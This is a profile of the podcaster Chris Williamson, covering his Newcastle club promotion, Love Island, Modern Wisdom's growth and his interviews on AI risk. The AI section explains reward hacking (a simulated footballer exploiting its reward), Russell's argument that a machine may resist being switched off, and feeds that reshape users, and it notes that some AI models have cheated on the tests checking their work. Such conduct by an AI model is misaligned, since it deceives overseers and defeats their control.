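# Chris Williamson: from Newcastle club promotion and Love Island to Modern Wisdom and its interviews on AI risk

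## Club promotion in Newcastle, Take Me Out and Love Island

Chris Williamson (born 1988) is an English podcaster from Stockton-on-Tees. Since 2018 he has hosted *Modern Wisdom*, a long-form interview show whose YouTube channel had about 4.5 million subscribers by November 2026. His guests include people who think artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction, so his choice of guests and questions affects what a large general audience hears about that risk. He came to podcasting from nightclubs and reality television, and nearly everything on record about those years comes from interviews he gave later.

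### Filling nightclubs

Williamson went to Newcastle University at 18 to study business. The course required an A and two Bs at A-level, and he had three Bs. He attributes the university's leniency to cricket, as he had bowled leg spin in the Durham Academy until he was 17. At his first seminar he sat next to a student called Darren, who became his business partner, according to *Chris Williamson*, a BBC News profile from October 2022. Williamson described the meeting in more detail to the podcaster Eric Jorgenson early that year, in *Self-reinvention & building leverage in podcasts with Chris Williamson*. He told Darren that he had spent all his money in freshers' week, and Darren, who had worked for an events company in Leeds, suggested a meeting where he could get a job handing out flyers. The two of them went from flyering to managing events and then to managing the city, and within a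 year they had their own franchise of Carnage, a brand that organises student bar crawls.

Their timing was lucky. Williamson recalls that between 2006 and 2010, Facebook showed events to enormous numbers of people and let organisers invite all their friends at once. The pair, whose company was Voodoo Events, used this to become known and moved on from bar crawls to weekly club nights.

A club promoter fills a nightclub for its owner. The owner has a building, a drinks licence and trained staff, but may not know anyone who wants to go out on a Thursday. The promoter knows plenty of people who do. The promoter keeps the ticket money and pays for the DJ, the publicity and sometimes a little rent, while the club keeps the bar money and pays for the drink, bar staff and security. This suits a student without capital because the promoter's costs barely change with the size of the crowd. If the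 DJ and flyers cost £1,000 and entry costs £5, the first 200 customers cover those costs and nearly all the ticket money after that is profit. The club's costs rise with the crowd because it has to buy more drink and replace more broken glasses.

The business was vulnerable because it had no signed contracts. In The Browser's *Chris Williamson on how Love Island cured his existential crisis*, an interview from about 2021, Williamson described handshake deals between promoter and venue, and businesses worth £100,000 a year that vanished within three weeks because a rival had won over the manager. He also could not sell the business, because its value lay in the two men who ran it and a buyer would get only a brand name.

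Williamson credits their success to treating promotion as a business, when other promoters treated it as a paid night out. They kept spreadsheets on which of their recruiters brought people in, and moved flyerers between street corners to see how the numbers changed. After his first degree, he came back from a season in Ibiza to find that Darren had committed them to a weekly Saturday event. He says he then worked 204 Saturdays in a row, just under four years, taking his holidays between Sunday and Thursday.

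Williamson says the company got more than one million people into clubs over 14 years. This makes sense only as a count of entries, since a student who came every week would be counted dozens of times a year. The total averages roughly 1,400 entries a week, which is believable if his other figures are accurate. By his account, when he spoke to Jorgenson the firm ran Thursday, Friday and Saturday nights in Newcastle with a team of about 350, most of them presumably part-timers and casual helpers, and it could draw 4,000 people at Halloween.

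By his own account, Williamson lost interest in university within six months, but he stayed for another four and a half years and left with a business degree and a master's in international marketing. He and Darren spent their placement year working for their own franchise and wrote their own reference. The university, unaware of this, named them Placement Students of the Year. He told Jorgenson that he finished his master's dissertation in 36 hours, and later told BBC News that it took 48 hours without sleep. He says the degrees added nothing to his ability to run a business, and he wishes he had studied philosophy or psychology. He calls club promotion the most formative thing he has done, and credits it with teaching him to take rejection and to notice who is on the way up, a habit he later applied to choosing podcast guests.

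### Take Me Out and the villa

Williamson had also modelled since he was 18, at what he describes as the bottom end of commercial work, for clients such as a crisp brand and a cosmetic dental clinic. In 2012 a modelling agency put him forward for *Take Me Out*, a Saturday-night dating show on ITV. He wanted what he calls "clout", partly out of vanity and partly because the more people knew him, the more came to his club nights and the more he earned. He told Jorgenson that he had never asked whether fame was a good thing, any more than he would have asked whether a person could have too much money.

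Three years later the casting producer of *Take Me Out* told him about a new programme, *Love Island*, which would put young single people in a villa in Majorca, film them around the clock and show the results most nights on ITV2. It revived a format last seen in 2006. Williamson told Jorgenson he said yes half for the exposure and half because of "YOLO" (you only live once). He had screen tests, a sexual health check and a psychometric assessment, then spent a week in what contestants called media lockdown. In BBC News' *Love Island*, an interview by its youth service Newsbeat from about 2019, he described having no phone and a chaperone who never let him out of sight. The production team housed the contestants in separate flats and staggered their gym sessions so that they wouldn't meet.

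The series began on 7 June 2015. Heart's *Love Island secrets* (2019) records that Williamson, then 27, was the first man to enter. The producers set every clock wrong, including those in the cars that took contestants on dates, and had the drivers change their watches. Contestants had no books or internet, and weren't supposed to talk much about the outside world, brands, or even the lockdown week, which was the one thing they all had in common. If they did, a voice over the tannoy stopped them. For example, Williamson said, he might start talking about the evolutionary reasons why men fight each other, and the voice would steer him back to who had snubbed whom the night before.

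He left on Day 19, after nearly three weeks, when the women in the villa chose which man should go and six of the seven named him. BBC News gives Day 19 in its 2022 profile but day 18 in its Newsbeat interview. Dominic Hewitson, in *Love Island star to podcast guru*, an ITV News article from March 2022, counts 18 days in the villa, which fits an arrival on Day 1 and a departure on Day 19. Williamson tends to say "about a month". The lockdown week would account for most of the difference.

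### The story of a turning point

Williamson now says that he spent his twenties as a big name on campus and a party boy by profession. He had had few friends at school in Stockton, and he took his standing in Newcastle nightlife as proof that he finally belonged somewhere. On Love Island, he says, he was shut in with people who really were extroverted and outgoing, and he saw that he had been "just playing a role", as he put it to BBC News. With nothing to read and nobody from home to talk to, he couldn't avoid the thought, and he left wanting to know who he was.

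His accounts from 2021 and 2022 agree on this much, but the crisis sounds more serious in some than in others. He told The Browser that it was a "borderline existential crisis" and Hewitson that it was a "mini" one. By the autumn of 2022 he was telling BBC News that he hadn't quite had a crisis in the villa, but that one had begun there. He stressed to Hewitson that the persona had been useful, since the company needed a club promoter and he had made himself into one. He told Jorgenson that he had kept it up for so long that he could no longer tell which opinions were his own.

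Williamson's account calls for some caution. By 2021 he was hosting a show about how to live, and the story of a *Love Island* contestant who discovers that he would rather be thinking helps to promote such a show. He had also told it often enough to repeat the same lines, and both The Browser and Jorgenson heard the joke about *Love Island* catapulting a man towards a life of virtue. He may also be overstating the programme's scale in hindsight. He has called *Love Island* the World Cup final of being a party boy, but in 2015 it was an untested revival with an average audience of about 570,000, whereas *Take Me Out*, by his own estimate, reached between four and ten million.

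Statements Williamson made nearer the time would resolve much of the uncertainty, but little from 2015 to 2017 can be found. Before the launch, HuffPost UK's *'Love Island' Contestants* mocked the line-up as budding philosophers and quoted one man's boast that he knew the cast of *Geordie Shore*, a reality show set in Newcastle. The man was probably Williamson, whom other coverage introduced as a friend of that cast. Only one headline, linked below The Browser's interview, describes his mood on leaving: "Newcastle promoter Chris Williamson feeling positive after Love Island exit". It doesn't suggest a man in crisis, but a promoter has good reason to sound cheerful when talking to the press about a television appearance, and he may well have been glad to leave.

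Williamson's first detailed recollections of *Love Island* date from June 2018, a few months into his own podcast, and describe how the show was made. Once a week, he said, the contestants left the villa unfilmed, which was "liberating as you could talk about anything". HuffPost UK's *'Love Island' Rep Addresses Claims Contestants Can Leave The Villa* took the remarks from *Modern Wisdom*. JOE's *The show isn't on the TV* credited them to Chronicle Live, a Newcastle news site, and added his description of a "villa producer" who came in to hurry storylines along. He still thought that viewers got an accurate picture. ITV replied that producers had occasionally taken contestants out, but at their own discretion and not on a fixed day. If Williamson remembers correctly, he had perhaps two or three days of free conversation during his 18 days on the show. He would then have been less deprived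 of it than the later picture suggests, though this doesn't contradict the rule about filming days.

The Newsbeat interview comes closer to Williamson's later story. In it he describes the tannoy, the boredom and the lack of any distraction from the situations in the villa, and he calls the whole experience very intense. He does not say that he was in the wrong place or that the experience changed his life. This is only weak evidence that he had not yet reached those conclusions, because Newsbeat wanted secrets about the programme rather than an account of his personal development. Two years later, he describes the same experiences as the cause of a change of direction.

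His working life changed more slowly than his account of *Love Island* suggests. After the show he went back to Newcastle and club promotion. In about 2019 he was still dividing his time between podcasting, promoting and modelling, and early in 2022, nearly seven years after the show, he still co-owned the events business, though Darren ran it day to day. He has also offered a second explanation, unrelated to the show. Towards the end of their twenties, he says, many men find that the values they held at 21 won't serve them at 31, a change he calls the "manopause". He was 27 when he went on *Love Island*. Most likely, the show sharpened a dissatisfaction that was coming anyway, and he later made it the turning point in his account. He seemed to allow for this when he told The Browser that the show had helped "at least a little bit".

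Williamson then began listening to a great many podcasts. On Joe Rogan's show, the American interview programme that did most to make three-hour conversations popular, he heard the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson, the neuroscientist Sam Harris and the biologist Bret Weinstein. On YouTube he watched the School of Life, the channel of the philosopher Alain de Botton. He dates the best of this material to 2016 to 2018, and describes his method as "crushing amounts of content". Peterson mattered most to him. Williamson named him first when Jorgenson asked for his heroes, and called him the gateway drug that led from partying to podcasting. Hearing these people partly gave Williamson permission to discuss subjects he had always been curious about, such as whether life exists elsewhere in the universe, but had kept quiet about because they seemed out of place at the door of a nightclub.

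Two friends, Jonny and Yusef of the fitness business Propane Fitness, invited Williamson onto their podcast. He jokes that they wanted the clicks because he had been on *Love Island*. They recorded in the Voodoo Events office, and the sound was terrible, but he enjoyed it enough to go back for several more episodes. He told BBC News that it felt like "a cross between a mental workout and therapy", and that he liked having to be precise because an audience was checking what he said. He started his own show in February 2018.

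## How Modern Wisdom grew, and the move to Austin

Williamson nearly called his podcast *Crushing a Tuesday*, a phrase he took from the American podcaster Tim Ferriss. In November 2022, he said on Creator Science, an interview podcast for people who make a living online, that he then woke up one morning with the name *Modern Wisdom* in his head. He released one episode a week in the first year and two a week in the second, and hardly anyone listened. He told Jorgenson that the show had five plays in one week of March 2018.

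After episode 18, his friend Dean, who handled the video, suggested putting the show on YouTube. YouTube began paying them once the channel had 1,000 subscribers, and they split the money equally. They made £25 in the first year and "a couple of hundred" in the second, according to BBC News. Williamson could continue on so little because he still had income from the nightclubs. By January 2020 the channel had about 20,000 subscribers, according to Podcast.co, a podcasting company that interviewed him then and again about 18 months later.

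### Turning pro

When the pandemic closed nightclubs in 2020, Williamson lost his club income but got back his working days and the two nights a week he had worked until 4am. He read *The War of Art*, in which the novelist Steven Pressfield urges creative people to "turn pro", and around May he decided to treat the podcast as a job.

Williamson went up to three episodes a week because he wanted the practice, had more people he wanted to talk to, and would have 50% more adverts to sell. He worried that the same number of plays would spread over more episodes, but most of his audience listened to every one, he told Eric Bandholz in *'Modern Wisdom' Is a Media Sensation* (2021). He also believes that people follow only a handful of podcasts and will drop one that publishes too rarely. But he sees each extra episode as another chance to say something stupid enough to end his career.

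He hired speech, theatre and comedy coaches to work on his diction and timing. He also listened back to his episodes and noticed that he said "mm-hmm" over his guests, so he studied how Oprah Winfrey uses nods and started nodding instead. He learned to ask shorter questions and to sit through silences. He told Jorgenson that "what do you mean?" is one of the best questions an interviewer has, because a host, unlike a guest, is allowed to be an idiot.

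When Podcast.co spoke to him again, around mid-2021, the channel had 217,000 subscribers, almost eleven times as many as in January 2020. He had not yet moved to the United States.

### How he makes the show

Much of Williamson's method for promoting the podcast comes from club promotion. He says every nightclub sells the same thing, people getting drunk in a room to music, so promoters can compete only on branding and anticipation. He thinks the same tricks work even better for podcasts, which differ from one another. He previews most episodes in his weekly newsletter, which had about 25,000 subscribers in December 2021 and 50,000 a year later. Every month or two he runs a full campaign for a famous guest, with teasers, a countdown and a more expensive shoot. He might announce that he is flying somewhere and leave the audience to guess who lives there. He defends clickbait as long as the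 episode delivers what the title promised.

He lets his social media team cut up the interviews as they like, but he told Bandholz that he chooses the YouTube titles and thumbnails himself, because channels become "soulless" when their owners hand over such decisions. He thinks a good title raises a question that the viewer wants answered. By late 2022 he was publishing three full episodes and three clips on YouTube each week, plus a short vertical video every day. He estimated that a clip with two million plays brought in about 20,000 subscribers, and a short with as many plays about 1,000. He used YouTube to find viewers he could turn into listeners, because it recommends new shows to people and audio apps mostly don't. He reckoned one audio play was worth about 100 YouTube plays.

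Choosing clips also changed how he interviews, because he began to notice good passages as they happened and to try for more of them. He describes this change as entirely good, but listening for clips gives a host a reason to prefer startling claims to careful ones.

He prepares less than his output might suggest. At first he thought his job was to get information out of the guest in as orderly a way as possible. By 2022 he was calling himself a "vibe architect" and warning against preparing too much, since a host who already knows the answer can't be surprised by it. He skims the guest's book for the most useful chapters, then listens to earlier interviews at normal speed to learn how the person talks. Jordan Peterson, for example, leaves such long pauses that an unprepared host talks over him. Jocko Willink, a former commander in the US Navy SEALs, had been curt on other shows, so Williamson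 was ready for one-word answers. This approach works well for stories and advice, but less well when a guest makes a disputed technical claim, because a host who has skimmed the book has little to check it against.

Williamson books his own guests. His pitch used to be a long email, but by 2022 it was two sentences listing famous people he had already interviewed. He asks guests to recommend him to their friends, and months later he might send a short note of congratulations on a new baby. If a potential guest is gaining recognition, he may wait three months until they are better known. He believes an audience will tolerate a very contentious conversation about once a month.

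In April 2025 he described his choices differently. According to Shortform's summary of his *3.5M Q&A* (2025), he said he makes the show for himself, follows his curiosity and doesn't start from what the audience wants. He called the show a "thinly veiled autobiography". Both accounts can be true if he chooses subjects out of curiosity and draws on his experience as a promoter for the date, title and thumbnail.

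### Peterson, Austin and Rogan

Williamson first interviewed Jordan Peterson, one of his heroes, in April 2021, after getting to know Peterson's daughter Mikhaila, also a podcaster, online. Podcast.co's two subscriber counts are too far apart in time to show how many people the episode brought in, but Williamson could now mention Peterson in his emails. He says famous guests bring new listeners when they share an episode, while guests with an ordinary following make no visible difference.

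Early in 2022 he flew to Texas to interview Peterson again, for *Your Life Is Built For More* (#436), and then travelled with him for more than a week. BBC News dates his move to Austin to the start of that year. But when Jorgenson asked him that winter whether he lived there full-time, he answered "not yet", so the move probably took some months. He began in an Airbnb, where he taped a free paper towel over a cheap lamp to soften the light. He was still using the lamp and the towel in November.

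His reasons for moving have to be inferred. Darren was running the club business, and Williamson could record the podcast anywhere with an internet connection. Joe Rogan was based in Austin, and Williamson thought the top podcasters were a small group who met through one another's shows. In the 2025 question-and-answer episode, he said high taxes, the cost of living and a lack of opportunity were driving entrepreneurs out of Britain. Shortform counts him among those who left, but he was speaking about entrepreneurs in general, three years after his own move.

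In late 2022, after the move to Austin, he was still interviewing nearly everyone by video link, because bringing three guests a week to the city seemed too much to ask. He travelled to record his biggest guests, bringing a crew and cinema cameras.

Austin did give him an easy journey to Rogan's studio. In July 2022, while he was recording an episode to mark 400,000 subscribers, someone asked when he would appear on Rogan's show. "I honestly don't think the guy knows who I am," he replied. He went to the gym and came back to an Instagram message from Rogan. The episode, almost three and a half hours long, came out on 2 August, according to upcarta's *#1851* (2022). Rogan's guests come from all over, so Williamson might well have received the invitation even if he had still been living in Newcastle. He told BBC News that it justified the risk of leaving a successful business, and around the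 end of that summer he gave up his part in the club company.

The channel grew faster after the move to Austin. By Williamson's own figures, it gained roughly 24,000 subscribers a month between February and July 2022, and over 40,000 a month from then until late November. He told Creator Science that his graph of plays was "essentially flat" until the beginning of 2022. That doesn't show that the move caused the growth, because compounding growth always looks flat until the latest stretch. He also admitted that he had thought he was "smashing it" two years earlier. The channel's fastest recorded growth, in proportion to its size, was the elevenfold rise of 2020 and 2021, when he was still in England.

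### The audience in figures

The subscriber counts are reasonably reliable because YouTube displays them publicly. The download totals, which count each fetch of an audio episode, generally come from the show itself. The table also draws on Williamson's 2023 introduction on the British interview podcast *TRIGGERnometry*, a 2025 report by the business news site BusinessCloud, and *Chris Williamson PR* (2026), a profile on the public relations trade site Everything-PR.

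| Date | YouTube subscribers | Downloads or views | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | about 20,000 | | Podcast.co |
| Mid-2021 | 217,000 | | Podcast.co |
| December 2021 | about 250,000 | 30 million downloads | Williamson, to Bandholz |
| October 2022 | 525,000 | over 80 million downloads | BBC News, without naming a source |
| November 2023 | | over 200 million downloads | *TRIGGERnometry*, introducing him as a guest |
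| April 2025 | 3.5 million | | Williamson, in his question-and-answer episode |
| Mid-2025 | | over 1 billion downloads | BusinessCloud, without naming a source |
| January 2026 | 4 million | | Williamson, reported by Everything-PR |
| November 2026 | 4.51 million | about 1.32 billion YouTube views | vidIQ, a YouTube analytics firm, quoted by Everything-PR |

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the channel grew about 8.6-fold, from 525,000 subscribers to 4.51 million. Williamson celebrated two million subscribers in about May 2024 and 3.5 million in April 2025, a gain of well over 100,000 a month. Growth then slowed, and the channel took 19 months to add another million.

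The download totals look less reliable. Going from 30 million to 80 million in ten months would take five million downloads a month. Yet in February 2022 Williamson told Jorgenson that the show was getting about a million audio plays a month, plus a couple of million on YouTube. Either the audio audience multiplied almost at once or, more likely, the "downloads" include YouTube views. Creator Science gave a total of 70 million in November 2022, a month after BBC News had reported more than 80 million. The billion may also combine downloads and YouTube views. A fan who plays every episode adds more than 150 a year to these totals, so they don't measure how many people follow the show.

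Spotify's rankings are better evidence of how the show compares with others, because Spotify compiles them from its own data. Williamson said *Modern Wisdom* was the eighth biggest podcast in the world in Spotify's review of 2025, and Epigram, a student newspaper at the University of Bristol, also puts it in that year's global top ten. He has kept up the pace he set in 2020. According to Everything-PR, episode #1124 came out on 16 July 2026, and Podcast Insider's *Modern Wisdom* page dates #1166 to 22 October, so he averaged three episodes a week between them.

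### Sponsors, drinks and tours

Advertising funded the show in 2021, when Williamson told Bandholz that he had gone from one advert per show to a maximum of three. By April 2025 he had relaxed the limit, and the *Modern Wisdom* page on Apple Podcasts listed three or four sponsors for each of its eight latest episodes, including the online shop software Shopify, the supplement powder AG1 and the electrolyte drink LMNT. He has not published the show's revenue.

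All eight episodes also advertised Neutonic, Williamson's own company, which sells canned drinks containing nootropics, ingredients that are supposed to sharpen concentration. He launched it in November 2023 with the personal trainer James Smith and two business partners. Neutonic sold more than three million cans for $10 million in roughly its first 18 months, and raised $3.7 million at a valuation of $20 million, according to Tech.eu's *Nootropic startup Neutonic surges to $20M valuation with $3.7 raise* (2025). In April 2026 it raised another $6 million at a valuation of $60 million, and it expected more than $25 million in revenue that year, as Rehfeldt reported in *Nootropic Beverage Brand Neutonic Raises $6M, Targets Fitness Channels* (2026). It planned to spend the money on more shops in Britain and America and a launch in Australia, according to BevNET's *Neutonic raises 6m at a 60m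 valuation to accelerate global expansion* (2026).

These figures are sales and valuations, and the company has not said whether it makes a profit. Several of the 2025 investors were fellow influencers, and one investor, Alan Barratt of the sports nutrition brand Grenade, had known both Williamson and Smith since 2019, so the investors who accepted the $20 million valuation were not all strangers to them. The podcast clearly helps, since it advertises Neutonic three times a week for free.

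Williamson had done a live tour by mid-2024. Some time after the thousandth episode, he toured Australia, New Zealand and Bali, where thousands of people came to see him, according to a summary of his video *Man vs Australia (with Jimmy Carr)*. In 2024 he said he had sold a book to Portfolio in the United States and Hodder in Britain, and would hand in the manuscript at the end of the following summer.

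### Criticism of the show

Some of the sharper criticism has come from his own audience. When he began filming in front of a giant video wall in 2024, viewers called it narcissism and style without substance. He responded in his *2M Q&A*, the episode for two million subscribers. "We did 750 episodes from a spare bedroom," he said, according to Castmagic's transcript, many of them with "dusty academics" whose surnames nobody could pronounce. He was exaggerating a little, since he had been hiring cinema crews since 2022, but the show did start without an elaborate set.

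Another viewer asked whether he chose guests who supported his view of the world. "Yeah. Actually, I think so," he said. He said he was trying to find people who disagreed with him, but that guests to the left of centre were two or three times as hard to book. He had long been trying to book Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer. He gave his interview with Abigail Shrier, who had written a book against therapy for children, as an example of a challenging one. He said he had disagreed with a lot of it.

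Shrier is an odd choice to settle the matter, because Williamson himself says she looks from the outside like someone he would agree with. The Apple listing from April 2025 supports the viewer's point. In just over two weeks, Williamson published interviews with seven guests, including Douglas Murray of *The Spectator*, a conservative magazine, and Rob Henderson of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. None of the seven was a prominent figure on the left. Two weeks is a small sample, and left-wing guests may really be refusing him, but that wouldn't change the selection listeners hear.

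Four of those seven episodes were about love, dating or what women want, which helps explain why critics associate him with the "manosphere", a loose collection of podcasts, channels and forums for men whose content ranges from fitness tips to open hatred of women. Epigram listed *Modern Wisdom* alongside Rogan and the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson as a sign of the manosphere's strong influence on podcasting.

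A former fan, longpress, makes a more interesting complaint in *Orbiting the Manosphere*, an essay from about early 2025. The writer found Williamson genuine, humble and curious, and credits the show with better sleep, better food and regular exercise. But after months of listening to it morning and night, longpress was spending a lot of time alone and had less patience for ambiguity. The writer places *Modern Wisdom* at the mild end of a long spectrum and worries about where less sceptical listeners might go next. The essay wrongly places Williamson's origins in Essex and London, and longpress never went on to anything extreme, but its account of what heavy listening did to one person is more useful than a list of podcasts.

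In Shortform's summary, Williamson complains that people expect him to acknowledge everyone else's problems before he can talk about men's. In 2026 he discussed the manosphere with the documentary maker Louis Theroux, who had been investigating it. According to the show notes, the episode, *Is The Manosphere Really That Dangerous?* (#1070), covers whether anyone can talk about men's problems without being part of the manosphere.

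## How AI risk entered the show, 2018 to 2024

Williamson seems to have come to AI risk through two books by Oxford philosophers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that people might be unable to stop or correct a machine far more capable than themselves, so they would have to get its goals right before switching it on. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published on 5 March 2020, argues that reducing existential risk is the fundamental challenge of our time, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI accounting for more than half of that risk.

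An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. In one podcast conversation, a speaker who admired Bostrom's book doubted that falling birth rates could lead to "permanent unrecoverable collapse". A shrinking population might do enormous damage, but it could grow again later.

### What Williamson read

Williamson offers his listeners a free list of 100 books to read before they die. A reader has copied the non-fiction titles to The StoryGraph as the *Modern Wisdom Reading List*. *The Precipice* is first of the 87 titles in that copy and one of five books that Williamson considers essential. *Superintelligence* is thirteenth.

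It is harder to tell how much Bostrom's *Superintelligence* affected Williamson. Podcast Mentions, an index of podcast transcripts, lists 36 mentions of the book from *Modern Wisdom*, Joe Rogan's show and the business podcast *Acquired*. One speaker says, "I was obsessed by it for a while." Another has read it twice, and the one who discussed birth rates calls it one of the five best books of his life. Any of these speakers could be Williamson, but the entries don't name them, and guests such as the investor Peter Thiel have also discussed the book. The "five best" remark doesn't fit the reading list very well. Williamson also left *Superintelligence* out of an episode on ten books that had changed his life, though he included *The Precipice*.

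According to another index, Summify's *The Precipice*, someone recommended Ord's book as the best primer on existential risk during Williamson's conversation with the mathematician and podcaster Eric Weinstein. Given the reading list, it was probably Williamson.

### David Pearce and the early episodes

The earliest Modern Wisdom episode that clearly touches on the subject is *Transhumanism; How Biotechnology Can Eradicate Suffering* (#076), probably from around mid-2019, judging by its number. The guest was David Pearce, a co-founder of Humanity+, an organisation that promotes transhumanism, the use of technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Pearce wants to abolish suffering by editing genes. Most of the questions on Williamson's page for the episode are about genetics, such as whether parents could raise a child's baseline of happiness or empathy, but one is whether computers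 could emulate a human brain.

Superintelligence also came up in the Pearce episode. The term usually means a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, but here it also included the idea that it will become possible to "radically amplify our intelligence and machine intelligence", as Podcast Mentions quotes it. The difference matters because Bostrom warns of machines that far surpass people, and people would be better able to keep up if they could make themselves superintelligent too. Another entry, probably from the same conversation, traces the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later guest of Williamson's, to "Nick", presumably Bostrom, who had founded Humanity+ with Pearce.

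The index seems to run from newest to oldest, and two warm recommendations of *Superintelligence* appear below Pearce's entry. Williamson may therefore have been recommending the book even earlier, though both could come from Rogan's show.

Bostrom later told Williamson that public concern about AI risk had risen around 2015 and 2016 and then faded between about 2018 and 2020, according to Recall's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* (2024), a machine-made summary of their interview. Williamson started his podcast during that lull, so either way he was not following a fashion, and a philosopher of transhumanism was not an obvious choice for attracting listeners.

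### Brian Christian and the robot that cheated

On 20 March 2021 Williamson published an interview (#297) with Brian Christian, a programmer and the author of *The Alignment Problem*. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want it to. Modern Wisdom's episode notes describe it as giving a computer a set of examples, saying "do that", and waiting to see what goes wrong. They also mention a robot that cheated at football.

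This was probably one of the simulated footballers in Christian's book. Its programmers wanted it to score, but a beginner almost never scores and so has nothing to learn from, so they added a small reward for winning the ball. The player learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, which collected the reward with each touch but left it useless at football.

Stuart Russell, Williamson's next AI guest, had helped work out a remedy in 1999. Programmers can reward the state of the game instead of the action, and take points back when that state gets worse. If having the ball in midfield is worth one point and having it near the goal is worth three, moving it forward earns two points and moving it back loses two, so a player who shuffles back and forth gains nothing. This works well when somebody can say which states are good, which is fairly easy in football but much harder for a machine meant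 to improve a company or a country.

Learning from examples fails differently. A fortnight before the *Modern Wisdom* episode, Christian had discussed the self-driving vehicles of the early 1990s with Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A car that learns by copying a competent driver sees many examples of staying in lane, but almost none of recovering from a drift towards the verge. Its first small mistake therefore puts it in an unfamiliar position, where it is likely to make a larger one. Examples also reflect the prejudices of whoever produced them. If a firm's managers used to turn down good female applicants, a program trained on the firm's past hiring decisions will learn to turn them down too.

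Williamson's notes cover bias, the football story, the best ways to teach machines and "the danger if we don't get the alignment problem fixed". They list topics, not questions, so they don't show how hard he pressed Christian on any of them. It is difficult to get from the football player to the danger. Anybody watching could see that the player was cheating, and its programmers could change the reward. A catastrophe requires a system whose mistakes people notice too late or can no longer correct. Williamson opens his notes by calling the implications "pretty scary", whereas the 80,000 Hours interview covered the book's technical ideas one by one, including curiosity, imitation and uncertainty.

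Christian was struck by how fast the field was moving. People used to say "call me when AI can do X", he told Wiblin and Harris, and now it could do X. He said this 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026, AI models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some had learned to cheat on the tests meant to check their work.

### Stuart Russell on control

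Russell's interview (#364) followed on 28 August 2021, when the channel had a little over 200,000 subscribers. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a classic textbook on AI with Peter Norvig (Mindscape: *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*). His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about the control problem, which is how to keep authority over machines more capable than their makers. He described it to the World Economic Forum as having to "retain power over something more powerful than you forever". He thinks companies should not build such systems until they know how to control them.

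He also compares people with gorillas, whose future now depends on a cleverer species. He made the same comparison four years later in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the rival British podcast The Diary Of A CEO.

Russell blames the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed goal and it pursues that goal as effectively as it can. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Machines with quite different goals would have the same reason, even if nobody programmed them to want to survive.

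His remedy is to keep the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a four in five chance of bringing its owner a gain of 10 points and a one in five chance of bringing a loss of 20. If it goes ahead, the average gain is 4 points. If it asks first, and the owner vetoes the plan whenever it would do harm, the average gain rises to 8. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its owner in charge. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that it knows best, and it weakens if the owner often vetoes good plans or approves bad ones.

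Russell also told Williamson's audience how the social media feeds they already used could change them. The software behind a feed is rewarded when people click. It can get more clicks by learning what users like, but also by changing users until they are easier to predict. It doesn't need to understand politics or psychology to do this, because it can try different posts and keep whatever works. The following June, Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that nudging somebody hundreds of times a day can move them "a long way in terms of their beliefs, their preferences".

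This is a persuasive account of how manipulating people could improve a feed's results, but it is weaker evidence that feeds do it. A program that picks the post you are most likely to click next has no incentive to change your tastes over weeks, although it may change them by accident. The incentive arises in programs that learn from results over a longer period. Companies seldom publish enough about their feeds for outsiders to tell which kind they use.

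Williamson was early to both guests by the standards of general interview shows. Christian appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast, in June 2021, more than two months after *Modern Wisdom* (CHAI, *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*, 2021). Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures that December, the first computer scientist to do so (CHAI, *Stuart Russell*, 2021). Podcasts with more specialised audiences were earlier than Williamson. Brain Inspired, for example, released its episode with Christian in February (*Brian Christian*, 2021).

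Russell co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and Christian is an affiliate, so anyone who heard both interviews heard the views of one small research community. In 2021 many AI researchers still considered superintelligence too remote to worry about, and one of them would have made a useful third guest.

### After ChatGPT

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, has also been on the show. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns that whoever controls the first very capable AI systems could impose their values on the world permanently. AI is only one part of his general moral case for protecting future generations, so his episode probably has more to do with Williamson's interest in existential risk than with AI.

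In July 2023, Williamson spoke for 80 minutes to Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, for Modern Wisdom episode #650, *How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?* They discussed topics including the three biggest existential risks, whether a language model could become conscious simply by growing more powerful, and whether building a machine with general intelligence would be like creating "a god or a demon". Miller was a natural choice for Williamson, whose reading list is full of evolutionary psychology, but Miller doesn't build AI systems.

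The notes include the question of how legitimate the fears are, and Miller firmly believes they are legitimate. He made his case at length on Liron Shapira's podcast, *Doom Debates*. He thinks alignment may be impossible in principle and could in any case take millennia. He also says that humanity is already doing "incredibly well" and doesn't need to gamble on a machine to rescue it. In his view, whichever country builds superintelligence first loses.

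The argument that AI could rescue people is stronger for someone with an incurable illness, who has more to gain from faster progress than a healthy professor does. Miller answers that AI won't magically solve ageing or other big problems, but this is hard to reconcile with his fear of what the same machines could do. The two views are consistent if causing destruction is easier than solving such problems, or if the machines could help but don't.

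### Nick Bostrom and the solved world

Bostrom came on the show on 29 June 2024 (#803), when the channel had just passed two million subscribers. By then he had published *Deep Utopia*, about what purpose life would have if AI went well. One speaker in the Podcast Mentions index describes *Superintelligence* as "basically what happens if we get it wrong".

According to the timings in Recall's summary, about 50 of the conversation's 88 minutes were about utopia and its limits. The closing discussion of AI safety lasted less than seven minutes.

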